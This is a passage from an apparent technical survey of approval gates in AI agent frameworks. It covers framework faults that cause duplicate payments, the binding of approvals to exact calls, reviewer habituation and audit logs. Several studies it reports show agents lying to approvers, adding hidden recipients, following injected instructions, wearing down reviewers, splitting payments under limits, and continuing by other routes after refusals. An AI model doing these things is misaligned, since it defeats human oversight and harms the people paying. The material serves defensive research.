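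Replay satisfies the first property if it rebuilds the same values from the log without repeating any effects. A framework that never resumed anything would satisfy all six properties, so Khan also requires that a run can eventually finish.

Khan checked that one system can have all six properties by describing a correct system in TLA+, a language for specifying system designs, and having a program explore every state it could reach. The largest check covered 7.4 million states and found no violation. A machine-checked proof then extended the result to runs with any number of tasks.

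Even so, "different answers give different branches" and "one approval works once" can conflict. Suppose the manager has approved the payment, the supplier has the money, and another "approve" arrives for the same request. If this is a duplicate click, the framework should do nothing. If a developer has deliberately gone back to the saved approval to run the rest again, the framework should start a new branch, with a new payment. When the two messages are identical, no framework can get both cases right, and guessing doesn't help:

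```
P(do nothing) + P(start a new branch) ≤ 1
```

At least one of these probabilities is one half or less, so the framework gets that case wrong at least half the time. The message therefore needs a mark, such as a flag or a number, to indicate whether the sender wants a new branch.

### How the tests worked

Khan's tests are short scripts that call each framework's own functions for saving and resuming. Fixed Python functions replace the language model, so a script should give the same result every time, except in the tests of simultaneous answers, where timing matters. A typical script performs an action, pauses for approval, and then crashes or sends a second answer. Some crashes are exceptions raised at a chosen point. In others, Khan killed the whole process just after a particular save reached the disk, then resumed the run in a new process.

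Khan counted the actions outside the framework, because a framework's saved state can look correct even when an action has been repeated. In the tests with a real database, each simulated payment adds a row to a separate ledger, so a repeated payment appears as a second row. A lost row would make the count too low, so the ledger is unlikely to exaggerate the problem. Khan got the same results on a second machine, but nobody else has reported repeating the whole set of tests. The tests can show that a fault exists in a given version, but not how often users run into it.

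### Results for five frameworks

Khan tested the versions that were current in mid-July 2026. Besides LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows and CrewAI, they included AutoGen AgentChat and pydantic-graph, which comes from the makers of Monty. A dash means that Khan did not test the property:

| Property | LangGraph 1.2.9 | LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | CrewAI 1.15.2 | AutoGen 0.7.5 | pydantic-graph 1.107.1 |
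|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues from the recorded point | kept | kept, or weaker as documented | broken | – | kept |
| Effects at most once | kept after an approval, broken after a crash | kept, or weaker as documented | broken | kept | kept |
| Different answers, different branches | broken | kept | – | – | – |
| Saves only valid state | broken | kept | – | kept | kept |
| One approval works once | kept for one answer at a time, broken for simultaneous answers | kept | – | kept | kept |
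| Recovery depends only on saved state | kept | – | – | – | – |

"Broken" generally means that the framework's behavior contradicts its documentation or that it saves corrupt data without a warning. Khan also applies the label to simultaneous answers in LangGraph, but doesn't quote any promise from LangChain about them. "Weaker as documented" means that the framework repeats work and its documentation includes a warning about this. The supplier gets paid twice in either case, but the distinction matters for deciding who has to fix the problem.

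LlamaIndex Workflows has two values in some cells because it offers two ways to wait for a person. A developer can have one step ask the question and another receive the answer, so that no code repeats. A single step can instead call `wait_for_event` partway through, but a restored run then repeats the code before the call. If that code makes the ledger entry, repeating it makes a second one, as happens when a LangGraph node restarts.

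AutoGen has no approval step to test, so Khan restored the same saved state twice and checked that this caused no extra actions. AutoGen gives the saved state to the developer to store, and it was the only framework to reject a tampered copy with a clear error.

The results for pydantic-graph look better in the table than they would in practice. When Khan killed a run in the middle of a step, pydantic-graph failed to load the file it had saved, so the run never continued and no payment happened twice. Runs killed between steps resumed correctly, but an agent spends most of its time inside steps, waiting for a model or a tool. Version 2 of pydantic-graph removes the saving feature.

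In LangGraph, whether an effect repeats depends on why the run stopped. After an approval, LangGraph reuses the results of completed tasks. After a crash, it reran a completed task even though the result was already in the database, which contradicts the documentation. Khan killed a two-task run after each of its five saves, and LangGraph repeated completed work in all four cases where the run had not yet finished. A developer who has tested only approvals could easily miss this.

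LangGraph also saved invalid data without raising an error. Khan declared a list that could contain only text and had a node add an empty value to it. When this happened in the last step, nothing failed until other code tried to use the value. When it happened earlier, the next step failed, and LangGraph's functions for reading the run's state then failed too.

### A changed answer in LangGraph

LangGraph lets developers return to an earlier saved point, or checkpoint, and continue from there in a new branch. Khan paused a run for approval, answered yes, then went back to the same checkpoint and answered no. LangGraph still used the earlier yes instead of the new answer. The result was the same in five releases, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9, with state stored in memory, SQLite or PostgreSQL.

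LangGraph had saved the second answer but never used it. Khan traced this to the code that prepares a task to run, which works roughly like this:

```
answer(checkpoint, new_answer):
    if checkpoint already has a saved answer for this task:
        return the saved answer
    return new_answer
```

The rule exists to support replay, in which a run must take the same path as before when a developer repeats a request with the same answer. It fails only when the new answer is different. In Khan's formal model, giving each answer its own number fixes the problem, because repeating answer 1 returns the old result and answer 2 starts a new branch.

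Khan tested this explanation by using it to predict the results of four new experiments, recording the predictions before running them. For example, Khan predicted that three different answers to one approval would all produce the first answer's result, while answers to two separate approvals would stay separate. All four predictions were correct. A post in the LangChain forum thread *How to time travel to before interrupt and resume* describes the same rule in LangGraph's JavaScript version.

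The result was the same with a language model in the loop. Khan connected LangGraph to two Claude models and a tool that recorded a number. After the first approval, the tool ran once, with the number 10. When Khan answered the same approval request again with an edited decision, the tool ran a second time, still with 10. This happened in all 80 runs, 40 with each model. If a manager approved a payment of 4,200 dollars to a supplier and someone later corrected the amount to 4,000 by answering the same request again, the supplier could receive 4,200 dollars twice.

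According to LangChain's *Use time travel*, an approval step always runs again and waits for a new answer when a developer returns to an earlier checkpoint. But when Khan sent the new answer together with the request to go back, the old answer took precedence. LangChain's release notes for version 1.1.0 report a fix that stops replays from reusing old answers. Khan still found the fault in that version and later ones, so the fix evidently does not cover this way of resuming.

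### A hidden repeat in CrewAI

CrewAI has two ways to restore a run. Khan tested both with a program whose first step adds 1 to a saved total and whose second step adds 10. The first step finished, the second crashed, and Khan restored the run:

| | Final total | Times the first step ran |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 11 | 1 |
| Restored with `@persist` | 12 | 2 |
| Restored from a checkpoint | 11 | 2 |

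With `@persist`, CrewAI loaded the saved total of 1 and then ran both steps, which gave 1 + 1 + 10 = 12. The documentation for this feature doesn't specify whether completed steps run again, so Khan reports the result without claiming that CrewAI broke a documented guarantee. The developer can at least see from the wrong total that something went wrong.

CrewAI promises that its checkpoint feature will not repeat completed work. It again ran both steps, but it started from the original total of zero instead of the saved one, so the total was 0 + 1 + 10 = 11. That total is right even though the first step ran twice. If that step pays a supplier, the supplier receives two payments while the company's saved state shows one. Khan found the same fault in every release tested that has this restore feature, and also when killing the process instead of raising an exception.

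A developer who tests the agent by comparing its final state with the expected one would conclude that CrewAI had recovered correctly. To catch the repeated payment, the test has to count payments at the receiving end, for example in a test account at the bank.

### Several answers to one approval

If a second answer arrives after a LangGraph run has finished, LangGraph ignores it. Khan then had two processes answer the same waiting approval at the same time, as can happen when a message queue delivers the manager's click to two workers. Both processes performed the action, in all ten repetitions with SQLite and all ten with PostgreSQL, and neither reported an error. The order of events explains why:

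| Step | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads that the approval is waiting | reads that the approval is waiting |
| 2 | pays the supplier | pays the supplier |
| 3 | saves that the approval is used | saves that the approval is used |

To prevent the double payment, LangGraph would have to check the approval and mark it as used in a single atomic operation, which no other worker can interrupt. Using PostgreSQL is not enough, because the program must still specify that the two steps run atomically.

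Khan next varied the number of processes from 2 to 16 and spread their answers over up to 25 milliseconds. The 400 runs should have produced 400 actions, one for each approval, but they produced 2,628. With 16 processes starting together, one approval caused 16 actions in every repetition, on both databases. Khan tried no more than 16 processes, so one approval may be able to cause more than 16 actions. The duplicates also appeared on a cloud machine with a single processor, so the processes do not have to run at the same instant to cause them.

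The danger lasts as long as the approved step takes, because LangGraph does not reliably save that the approval is used until the step has finished. Khan measured this by making the step slower and spreading the answers from four processes over longer periods. These are the average numbers of actions per approval with SQLite:

| Length of the approved step | Together | Within 0.1 s | Within 0.5 s | Within 1 s | Within 3 s |
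|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 seconds | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 seconds | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

A payment that takes two seconds therefore leaves about two seconds in which another "approve", such as an impatient second click, can pay the supplier again. If the approved step also calls a language model, this period could be much longer.

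The problem is worse when the answers differ. Each process acted on its own answer, so if one manager approved the payment and another refused it, the money would still go out. LangGraph's saved state afterwards contains only one of the two branches, possibly the refusal. A developer reported a related fault in the forum post *A checkpointer that accepts two concurrent writers still scores conformance_level = FULL*. Two processes wrote to the same LangGraph run in PostgreSQL, and one process's final state became unreachable without either process raising an error.

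### Waiting for an answer worked

All three frameworks that can hold a run at an approval gate handled the wait itself correctly. Khan killed the process while it was waiting for a person's answer, then started a new one. The question was still pending, the earlier work was not repeated, and the approved action ran once with the answer given. Sending the answer again after the run had finished had no effect. Ordinary approvals with two Claude models in LangGraph also produced no repeated actions in 40 runs per model, although a sample of that size cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about 9 percent.

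LangGraph also matched each answer to the right branch when two parallel branches were waiting for approval. These cases matter most for a company with one manager, one worker process and a server that rarely crashes.

### Making the approval atomic

Khan built a package called REMIT that sits between LangGraph and its database. Its repair for simultaneous answers uses a table of claims that allows only one row for each saved approval:

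```
INSERT INTO claims (run, checkpoint) VALUES (12, 35)
```

As when workers claim a paused Monty run, only the first worker's command succeeds, and REMIT stops the second worker with an error.

The position of this command determined whether it prevented a duplicate action. Khan first put it where LangGraph saves the manager's answer. LangGraph saves the answer in the background while the step runs, so the second worker got an error only after it had performed the action. Khan then moved the command to the point where LangGraph reads the saved run, before it starts the step. With that change, the action happened once in all ten repetitions on each database. In another ten repetitions, with the workers on separate machines, the worker that lost did not start the approved step at all.

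The fault with changed answers had followed the same pattern. Storing each answer separately made no difference, but removing the old answer when LangGraph read the checkpoint fixed it. LangGraph reads the saved state, determines what to do, and only then notifies the storage component, so a check in that component has to act during the read.

The repair for simultaneous answers is off by default because LangGraph uses the same read operation to inspect a paused run as to resume it. With the repair on, if a developer opened the run to see what was waiting, REMIT would treat the approval as used, and the manager's real answer would then fail. Programs that only inspect runs have to add a setting to their requests to avoid this. The repair also works only for workers that share one database and use LangGraph's synchronous storage, and Khan did not test it during a network failure.

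Khan proved parts of REMIT's decision code correct, but not the whole package or its connection to LangGraph. The harness still needs an idempotency key in case the winning worker crashes during the payment.

Developers can avoid some of these faults by using a system built for durable execution. Khan ran the same kind of workload on one such system, DBOS, which passed every test, including a crash at the approval gate and a changed answer. DBOS took about three to five times as long as LangGraph to act on an answer, though this difference hardly matters when a manager takes two days to reply. However, Khan sent DBOS a duplicate answer only after the run had finished, so the test does not cover simultaneous answers.

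Another option is to keep the approval outside the framework. For companies whose approval system also carries out the job, LangChain advises treating the message that resumes a run as a sign that the person has returned, not as the decision. The agent submits the payment to the approval system and saves the payment's identifier. When the run resumes, the agent uses the identifier to look up what happened to the payment. If two workers resumed the run at the same time, both would look up the same payment and neither would make a new one.

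### Changes in later releases

LangGraph has changed since Khan's tests. Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a strict mode in version 1.2.20, released on 5 November, that rejects outdated answers to an approval request. The same release gives each approval request within a task its own identifier, so an answer can include the identifier of the request it belongs to. These changes should help when an answer arrives late or reaches the wrong request. They may not help with simultaneous answers, because both workers check the approval while it is still pending, so neither answer is outdated yet.

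LangGraph 1.2.12 and later can also check the form of a person's answer. For example, a developer can require a yes or no and an optional note, and LangGraph rejects anything else. The check does not cover the rest of the saved state, where Khan found the invalid list.

Companies that use LangChain's server software get some further protection. LangChain's *Agent Server changelog* reports that version 0.18 fixed a fault that let the server's queue start two runs of the same conversation at once. Another fix stopped the server from treating requests to start from an earlier checkpoint as answers to a pending approval. Developers who run LangGraph with their own workers do not get the queue's protection.

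Khan's test scripts were not public when the paper appeared, but a developer can recreate the most important test. Two processes answer the same approval at the same moment, and a ledger counts the resulting payments. The approved step should last a few seconds, because a very fast one may hide the fault. LangGraph releases new versions several times a month, so the test is worth repeating after each upgrade.

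### One-shot continuations in two processes

The LangGraph workers that answered one approval together were like two copies of a Monty snapshot. Each resumed its own continuation once, so even a one-shot rule enforced by a type checker would not have stopped them. Reading the same database row twice is enough to cause this, even if nobody deliberately copies a snapshot.

With its default settings, REMIT keeps its record of used approvals in each process's memory. Two processes therefore have separate records, and the action ran twice in all ten repetitions, just as it did without REMIT. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) raise the related concern that restoring an agent from an old checkpoint can repeat its actions or revive approvals it has already used.

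Workers therefore have to claim a run in shared storage first, but a language could make this step hard to forget. For example, the only function for loading a paused run could have this type:

```
claim_and_load : RunId -> Maybe (OneShot Continuation)
```

The function would claim the run in the shared database and return the continuation only if the claim succeeded. The database would then ensure that only one worker gets the continuation, and the type checker would ensure that this worker resumes it at most once. A developer who wants a second branch, for example to rehearse the payment, would need to request it explicitly through a separate function.

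## Tying an approval to the action that runs

If workers must claim a run in a shared database, one approval releases one continuation, but the claim doesn't establish what the manager agreed to. Clicking "approve" could mean that the program may continue, or that the company may make one particular payment. The difference matters whenever the company makes a different payment from the one the manager read about.

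### Releasing a program or authorising a payment

Touba, a programming language for agents, has a checkpoint statement that releases a program. Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026), in *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems*, describe it alongside a formal rule that authorises a single operation. Adapted to invoices, their example of a checkpoint looks like this:

```
for inv in invoices
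    human.approve with context as inv into approval
    Pay with invoice as inv into receipt
```

When the program reaches `human.approve`, Touba saves the continuation and waits. If the manager approves, the program resumes, makes the payment, and stops again at the next invoice. If the manager refuses the second invoice, the program does not pay it, but the first payment stands.

Nothing ties the checkpoint to the line of code after it, so the manager's approval would let that line run even if it paid a different invoice. The formal model also records each decision under the checkpoint's place in the code, which is the same for every invoice in the loop. A stray second click on the first invoice could therefore release the second payment, unless the harness checks which invoice the manager meant. Lo and colleagues say that consent to exact arguments needs a separate mechanism.

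Their formal rule provides one. It belongs to a small model, the kernel, which decides when a tool may run:

1. The kernel creates a request containing the tool, its arguments and a new number `u`.
2. If the request needs approval, the kernel waits.
3. It accepts a favourable decision only if the decision is for number `u`.
4. It runs the request, provided the other checks pass, the run is still active and the limit on tool calls allows it.

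No step changes a request after the kernel creates it, so an operation runs with the same arguments that were waiting for approval. Lo and colleagues proved by hand that the kernel never runs an operation without the approval it requires. They also used a program to explore 203,712 states of a finite version, and the program caught all ten variants they had deliberately weakened.

Touba does not use this rule. In its formal account, the setting that makes a tool call need approval is always false, and people decide only at checkpoints. If a company wrote its invoice agent in Touba, the language would provide the pause, but the company would have to build the link between an approval and a particular payment.

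### The steps of a bound approval

Banks already have to make this link. Under European rules for remote payments, the code that a customer enters must be tied to the amount and the payee, and changing either one invalidates it. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, apply the same idea to agents. They built a gateway called ASU that stands between the agent and its tools and runs on a separate machine. An approved payment goes through these steps:

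1. The gateway normalises the call, which means putting it into one standard form. It fixes the order of the fields and the format of each value, and rejects any argument that the tool does not declare.
2. It computes a digest of that form. Changing any field changes the digest.
3. Trusted code writes the manager's description from the same form.
4. The manager approves, and the gateway records consent to that digest, with an expiry time. In ASU, the manager's phone signs the digest.
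5. Before the payment, the gateway marks the approval as used, in a single atomic operation.
6. The gateway executes the call it stored in the first step.

Suppose the gateway stores this call on Tuesday:

```
operation   pay
payee       Northfield Supplies, account ending 1182
amount      420000 cents, USD
invoice     INV-317
```

The manager approves it on Thursday. Meanwhile the agent has matched the invoice again and now asks to pay Northfield Services. The new call has a different digest, and nobody has approved that digest, so the gateway refuses and no money moves. If the agent sends only the approval's identifier, the gateway pays Northfield Supplies, because that is the call it stored. Weaker approvals would let the wrong payment through:

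| What the approval covers | What happens when the payee changes |
|---|---|
| The run | The program continues and pays Northfield Services |
| The next use of `pay` | Northfield Services gets the money, and the approval is used up |
| This exact call | The gateway refuses to pay Northfield Services |

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses the middle case with an attacker who gets the agent to make an extra call. The attacker's call uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the call the user wanted. When the approval covers exact arguments, the extra call can run only if it is identical to the approved one.

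*Agenra* (2026), a proposed language for authorising agents' actions, is stricter still. A permit covers each argument's source as well as its content, so the same text from another source needs a new approval. A permit is also used up even if the tool fails, which prevents a second payment but means asking the manager again after every failure. A harness that retries with the same idempotency key could reasonably count the retry as part of the approved call.

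If normalising gives two different calls the same form, approval of one covers the other. If it can give one call two forms, the gateway refuses genuine payments. *Faramesh* (2026) proposes a standard form that does not depend on the agent's framework, so that equivalent requests always match. Kodathala and colleagues found a mild fault of the second kind in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which writes decimal numbers the way Python does. Three of five sample numbers would have a different digest in a checker written in another language. The fault can only block an action, and a company can avoid it by recording amounts in whole cents.

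### Which agent frameworks bind approvals

Kodathala and colleagues also examined approvals in ten existing agent runtimes, running nine of them with a scripted stand-in for the model. They asked whether anyone could change what runs after the approval. An approval mechanism passed if it resisted both a party that can resume the run and a party that can write to the stored state. Resisting only the first counted as partial. Letting the approver edit the arguments was not a fault. They could measure this for eight mechanisms:

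| Mechanism | Result | Arguments that run after approval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | pass | the ones stored under the call's identifier |
| AutoGen's approval for running code | pass | exactly the code that the person approved |
| MCP's Python kit | pass | the ones the server has kept |
| Google ADK | partial | the ones in the session store |
| LangGraph | fail | whatever the saved run contains on resuming |
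| Agno | fail | whatever the saved run contains on resuming |
| Pydantic AI | fail | the ones in a message history that the caller supplies |
| CrewAI's hook before tool calls | fail, low severity | the ones left after any later hooks |

In the three that passed, the message carrying the approval cannot introduce new arguments. The part of the system that makes the call already has the original ones, and the OpenAI kit also rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ. Preventing whoever resumes the run from changing the call can be enough, even without a digest. In the four that failed, a step after the approval can still change the call.

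These results cover only each framework's documented approval feature, and a careful developer can add protections. For example, the weakness in LangGraph matters much less if only the company's own trusted service can resume a run. The tests did not cover Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, whose code is proprietary.

### What the manager reads

Binding an approval to a call doesn't help if the manager misunderstands the call. MCP's kit passed the binding test, but the form it uses to ask the user a question shows whatever message the server sends. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests. Under MCP's specification, developers should use a different method for sensitive questions.

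ASU writes the description from the normalised call. The title names every recipient, the body lists every argument, and anything the agent says about the action goes in a box marked as untrusted. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 15 language models acting as approvers. In one case, the user had asked for a report to go to a manager, and the agent added a hidden recipient without mentioning it. All 15 models approved the request when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown ASU's.

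Across 23 harmful requests, the catch rate rose from 0.30 with the agent's descriptions to 0.98 with the trusted ones. With the trusted descriptions, the models also refused 16 percent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, compared with none when they read the agent's descriptions. In 88 of these 103 refusals, the models cited placeholder text that the test materials used in place of a real message. Without those 88, the refusal rate would be about 2 percent.

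No people took part, so the results are evidence about automated approvers only. In tests with simulated approvers, the benefit depended on whether the approver relied on the agent's explanation. When agents lied about what they were doing, attacks succeeded 54 percent of the time if the approver had only the agent's account, and 3 percent of the time if a careful approver had the trusted description. Even with ASU, attacks succeeded 54 percent of the time against an approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. Removing the explanation cut this to 5 percent. The language models mostly ignored the explanation, but a busy manager might well read it and skip the list of arguments.

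Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic reviewer that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed tool calls, but not the agent's own text or the tools' output. Including the text and output made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

Showing the description on a separate phone made no measurable difference in the ASU tests. The phone would matter if an attacker controlled the computer's screen, but none of the simulated attackers did.

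### What a stored continuation contributes

When a handler catches `pay(payee, amount)`, the program has already computed both arguments. The continuation needs only a receipt, and resuming it cannot change the pending payment. A continuation stored with its pending call therefore provides much of what a bound approval needs, because the harness can execute the stored call. If the harness instead asks the model to propose the payment again after the approval, the model may produce a different call.

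Anyone with write access to the harness's storage can still alter the saved call, as with Monty's snapshots, which is why Google ADK's result was only partial. Storing a digest in the same database helps little, because the same person can replace it too. A signature made with a key on the manager's phone would expose the change. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a proposal that is not an adopted standard, would have the approver sign the action's digest together with the policy that applied, the proposer's identity, and an expiry time.

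A continuation also doesn't affect whether the manager gets a truthful description. The harness has to write the description from the pending call and refuse values it cannot display properly, such as the supplier object that Monty turns into meaningless text.

Finally, the world can change while the call stays the same. Suppose the stored call contains only the supplier's name, and the harness looks up the account number when it pays. If someone edits the supplier's record on Wednesday, the money goes to another account on Thursday even though the digest still matches. The harness should look up the account before it computes the digest, so that the manager approves the account as well as the name. It also has to compare the call with current records just before paying, as it does after any long wait.

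*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) builds a similar check into a general system. For actions such as applying a patch, the permission covers the action's effect on a recorded state of the target, because the same patch can do something different to another version of a file. The system checks the effect against that state and uses up the permission before acting. In 400 test runs with a coding agent, no unauthorised action got through, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely. The target can still change between the check and the action. Lo and colleagues note that closing this gap requires support from the outside service, for example a bank that rejects a payment if the invoice has already been settled.

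### Whether anyone reads the request

Tying an approval to an action is wasted effort if the manager approves everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97 percent of permission prompts. An earlier article put the figure at 93 percent. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so a high rate does not by itself show carelessness. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they do say no when a question is rare and worth thinking about.

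Anthropic tested more directly whether people pay attention to permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The company published these figures to explain why it was making that reviewer the default. The testers also had less to lose than real developers because they were not working on their own projects. Both are reasons for caution about the overall refusal rate, but they less easily explain the decline within a session.

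Automatic reviewers sometimes treat an earlier permission as covering a new action, a mistake that binding is meant to prevent. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude Code had overstepped, the reviewer missed 17 percent. In most of these misses, it recognised the danger but made this mistake. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to overwrite the code's shared history.

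Other studies also suggest that people approve much of what agents do, though none establishes why. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who review code written by agents approve more of it over time and write 28 percent fewer comments. The researchers think habit explains this better than learned trust in a reliable agent, because a reviewer with well-founded trust could approve more and still inspect the code as closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests pressure to deliver as another possible cause. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40.3 and 66.8 percent of the overreaching actions they were prompted about, depending on how the permission system worked.

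Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have either turned off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Nearly half of active command-line users have written their own rules for allowing shell commands. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which in practice permits almost any action. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of agent products that such choices keep widening the agent's permissions, and that no product has a principled way to narrow them again.

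ASU offers a more limited form of "always allow". After approving a payment, the manager can permit similar ones, but only to the same account, up to a maximum amount, for a set number of uses and until a set date. In the simulations, this helped a fairly attentive approver, who no longer had to judge each later request. But with a careless approver, attacks that tried to extend a permission to a new recipient succeeded 70 percent of the time instead of 30, because one careless click also approved later requests.

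An agent can also wear a person down with repeated requests. Kodathala and colleagues could measure whether a mechanism limited the number of requests in a run for seven mechanisms, and none of them did. ASU allows one open request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. Even so, a simulated approver eventually approved a harmful request in 45 to 60 percent of trials.

A refusal should cover more than an approval does. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the limit. If the manager refuses to pay Northfield Services and the refusal is tied to that exact call, the agent could still ask to pay 4,199 dollars instead. The manager needs a way to reject the whole course of action, for example by having the harness drop the continuation and block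 further payments for that invoice.

### When each step is permitted

Some harm is visible only across several requests. If only payments above 1,000 dollars need approval, an agent can pay 4,500 dollars in five parts without approval. The harness can catch this with a limit on the total paid over a period. In the ASU tests, splitting a payment always worked without such a limit and never worked with one.

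A running total does not help when the harm depends on where data came from. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note make the agent write the full invoice rows to a file called `report.csv`. The agent then requests approval to send this file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, but an approval bound to that exact call would still let the agent send data the user wanted to keep private.

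Their system, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, records each tool call with its actual arguments and effects, without relying on the agent's account. It also keeps track of each file's ancestry, meaning the data the file may have come from. When the agent writes a file from several inputs, the file inherits the ancestry of all of them:

```
ancestry(new file)  ⊇  ancestry(input 1) ∪ ... ∪ ancestry(input k)
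```

An effect handler could supply much of the record, since it receives every operation. But it has no information about what the program does with the rows between reading and writing, so it would have to assume that the file contains something from everything the program has read. This assumption is cautious, because the agent may have copied nothing from some of the inputs.

Before an action with outside consequences, the system works out the combined effect and compares it with the user's restriction. The result is "allowed", "violation", or "unknown" if part of the history is missing. The reviewer sees the user's restriction word for word, the exact pending action, and a sentence connecting the action to its history (for example, that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows), but not the result of the comparison. The reviewer can check the sentence about the history by opening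 the recorded events behind it.

Hossain and colleagues tested the screen on 80 volunteers, with 20 people using each of four designs. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them harmful:

| What the reviewer sees | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
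| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The ledger contains the same facts as the full log, so the difference between the last two rows measures the value of connecting those facts. After adjustment, the ledger reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the true effect could be zero. The ledger did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either design. Harmful requests would also be much rarer in a real company than the one in two in this study, which makes approving out of habit a bigger problem.

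The recording system was more effective when it blocked actions itself. Hossain and colleagues ran two small open-weight models on tasks with planted attacks, 120 runs each. Without blocking, the agents carried out the forbidden action in 52 and 58 runs. When the system blocked every action it labelled "violation" or "unknown", those numbers fell to 6 and 7, and each agent completed 4 fewer of 120 ordinary tasks. Without ancestry, the share of multi-step violations that the system detected fell from 86 to 60 percent.

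Blocking prevents more ordinary tasks from being completed when the record has gaps. When part of the history was missing, stopping every "unknown" cut the share completed to 76.7 percent. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a person instead, with a note of what is missing. The manager would then get fewer questions, and only those that the software cannot resolve.

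## Keeping an audit record

Months after a manager approves a payment, an auditor may ask whether the company paid what the manager approved, or why another invoice from that week went unpaid. By then the program has ended, and the auditor has only what the harness and other systems recorded.

### Which events to record

ETAS, the language whose compiler checks that approval requests come before writes, also defines a log of each run. Tan and colleagues call it an event trace. Each entry contains an operation's name, its arguments, and what happened to it:

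| What happens to the operation | Entries in the trace |
|---|---|
| It breaks the contract on order | denied |
| A handler inside the program answers it | requested, handled |
| The function did not declare it, or `grant` refuses it | requested, denied |
| The outside service fails to carry it out | requested, failed |
| The outside service carries it out | requested, committed |

A "handled" entry also identifies the handler that gave the answer.

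An approval request is itself an operation, so a request that the manager refuses still commits and does not produce a "denied" entry. The program then skips the payment. The formal trace leaves answers out, so an approval request produces the same two entries whether or not the manager agrees, and a company's log has to add the answers.

Suppose the invoice program calls `request_approval` before it pays. With answers included, the log of an approved run looks like this:

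```
1  requested  record_invoice(Northfield Supplies, 4200)
2  committed  entry 118
3  requested  request_approval(Northfield Supplies, 4200)
4  committed  yes, from the manager
5  requested  pay(Northfield Supplies, 4200)
6  committed  receipt R-77
7  requested  send_email(Northfield Supplies, 118, R-77)
8  committed  sent
```

If the manager refuses, the log ends at line 4:

```
4  committed  no, from the manager
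```

If the program ignored the refusal and tried to pay anyway, two more lines would follow:

```
5  requested  pay(Northfield Supplies, 4200)
6  denied     no approval for this payment
```

In a rehearsal, a handler called `preview` answers every operation:

```
1  requested  record_invoice(Northfield Supplies, 4200)
2  handled    by preview: sample entry
3  requested  request_approval(Northfield Supplies, 4200)
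4  handled    by preview: yes
5  requested  pay(Northfield Supplies, 4200)
6  handled    by preview: sample receipt
7  requested  send_email(Northfield Supplies, sample entry, sample receipt)
8  handled    by preview: sent
```

ETAS's contract on order accepts both the simulated approval and the manager's, but an auditor can tell them apart at line 4. A program that answered its own approval request would leave the same kind of entry as the simulated approval.

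A log of only completed tool calls would omit most of this. For the refused run, it would contain only ledger entry 118. It would look the same if the manager had not answered yet, if the server had crashed, or if the program had ignored the refusal and tried to pay. For the rehearsal, it would be empty, or it would show a payment that never happened if the logging code sat between the program and `preview`.

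Some harnesses lose refused requests. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports runs of unmodified SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent refused the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the refusal. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the saved records lacked tool calls that the model had made, though each looked complete.

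The formal ETAS trace records a request and its outcome in a single step. A real harness should record them separately, so that a request without a recorded outcome indicates a payment that is still pending or was interrupted by a crash. ETAS's rules treat a failed operation as one that never committed, but a payment that timed out may have gone through. The harness should therefore record "failed" only after the bank confirms that the payment did not go through.

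### Why a framework's own account is weak evidence

Frameworks save state so that a run can continue, and a state that is good enough for that can still be an inaccurate record of what happened. CrewAI, for example, restored a run with the correct total after running its first step twice. Usually, only the framework writes its records. Dai and colleagues had a language model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework, and it found none. The best three kept an append-only log that the framework itself wrote. A model from another company checked the verdicts and also found no such record.

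Careful reading does not make up for this. The researchers changed one item in each of 115 records, for instance by turning a failed test into a passed one, and asked readers whether anyone had altered the record:

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Three people, by majority | 37% | 10% |

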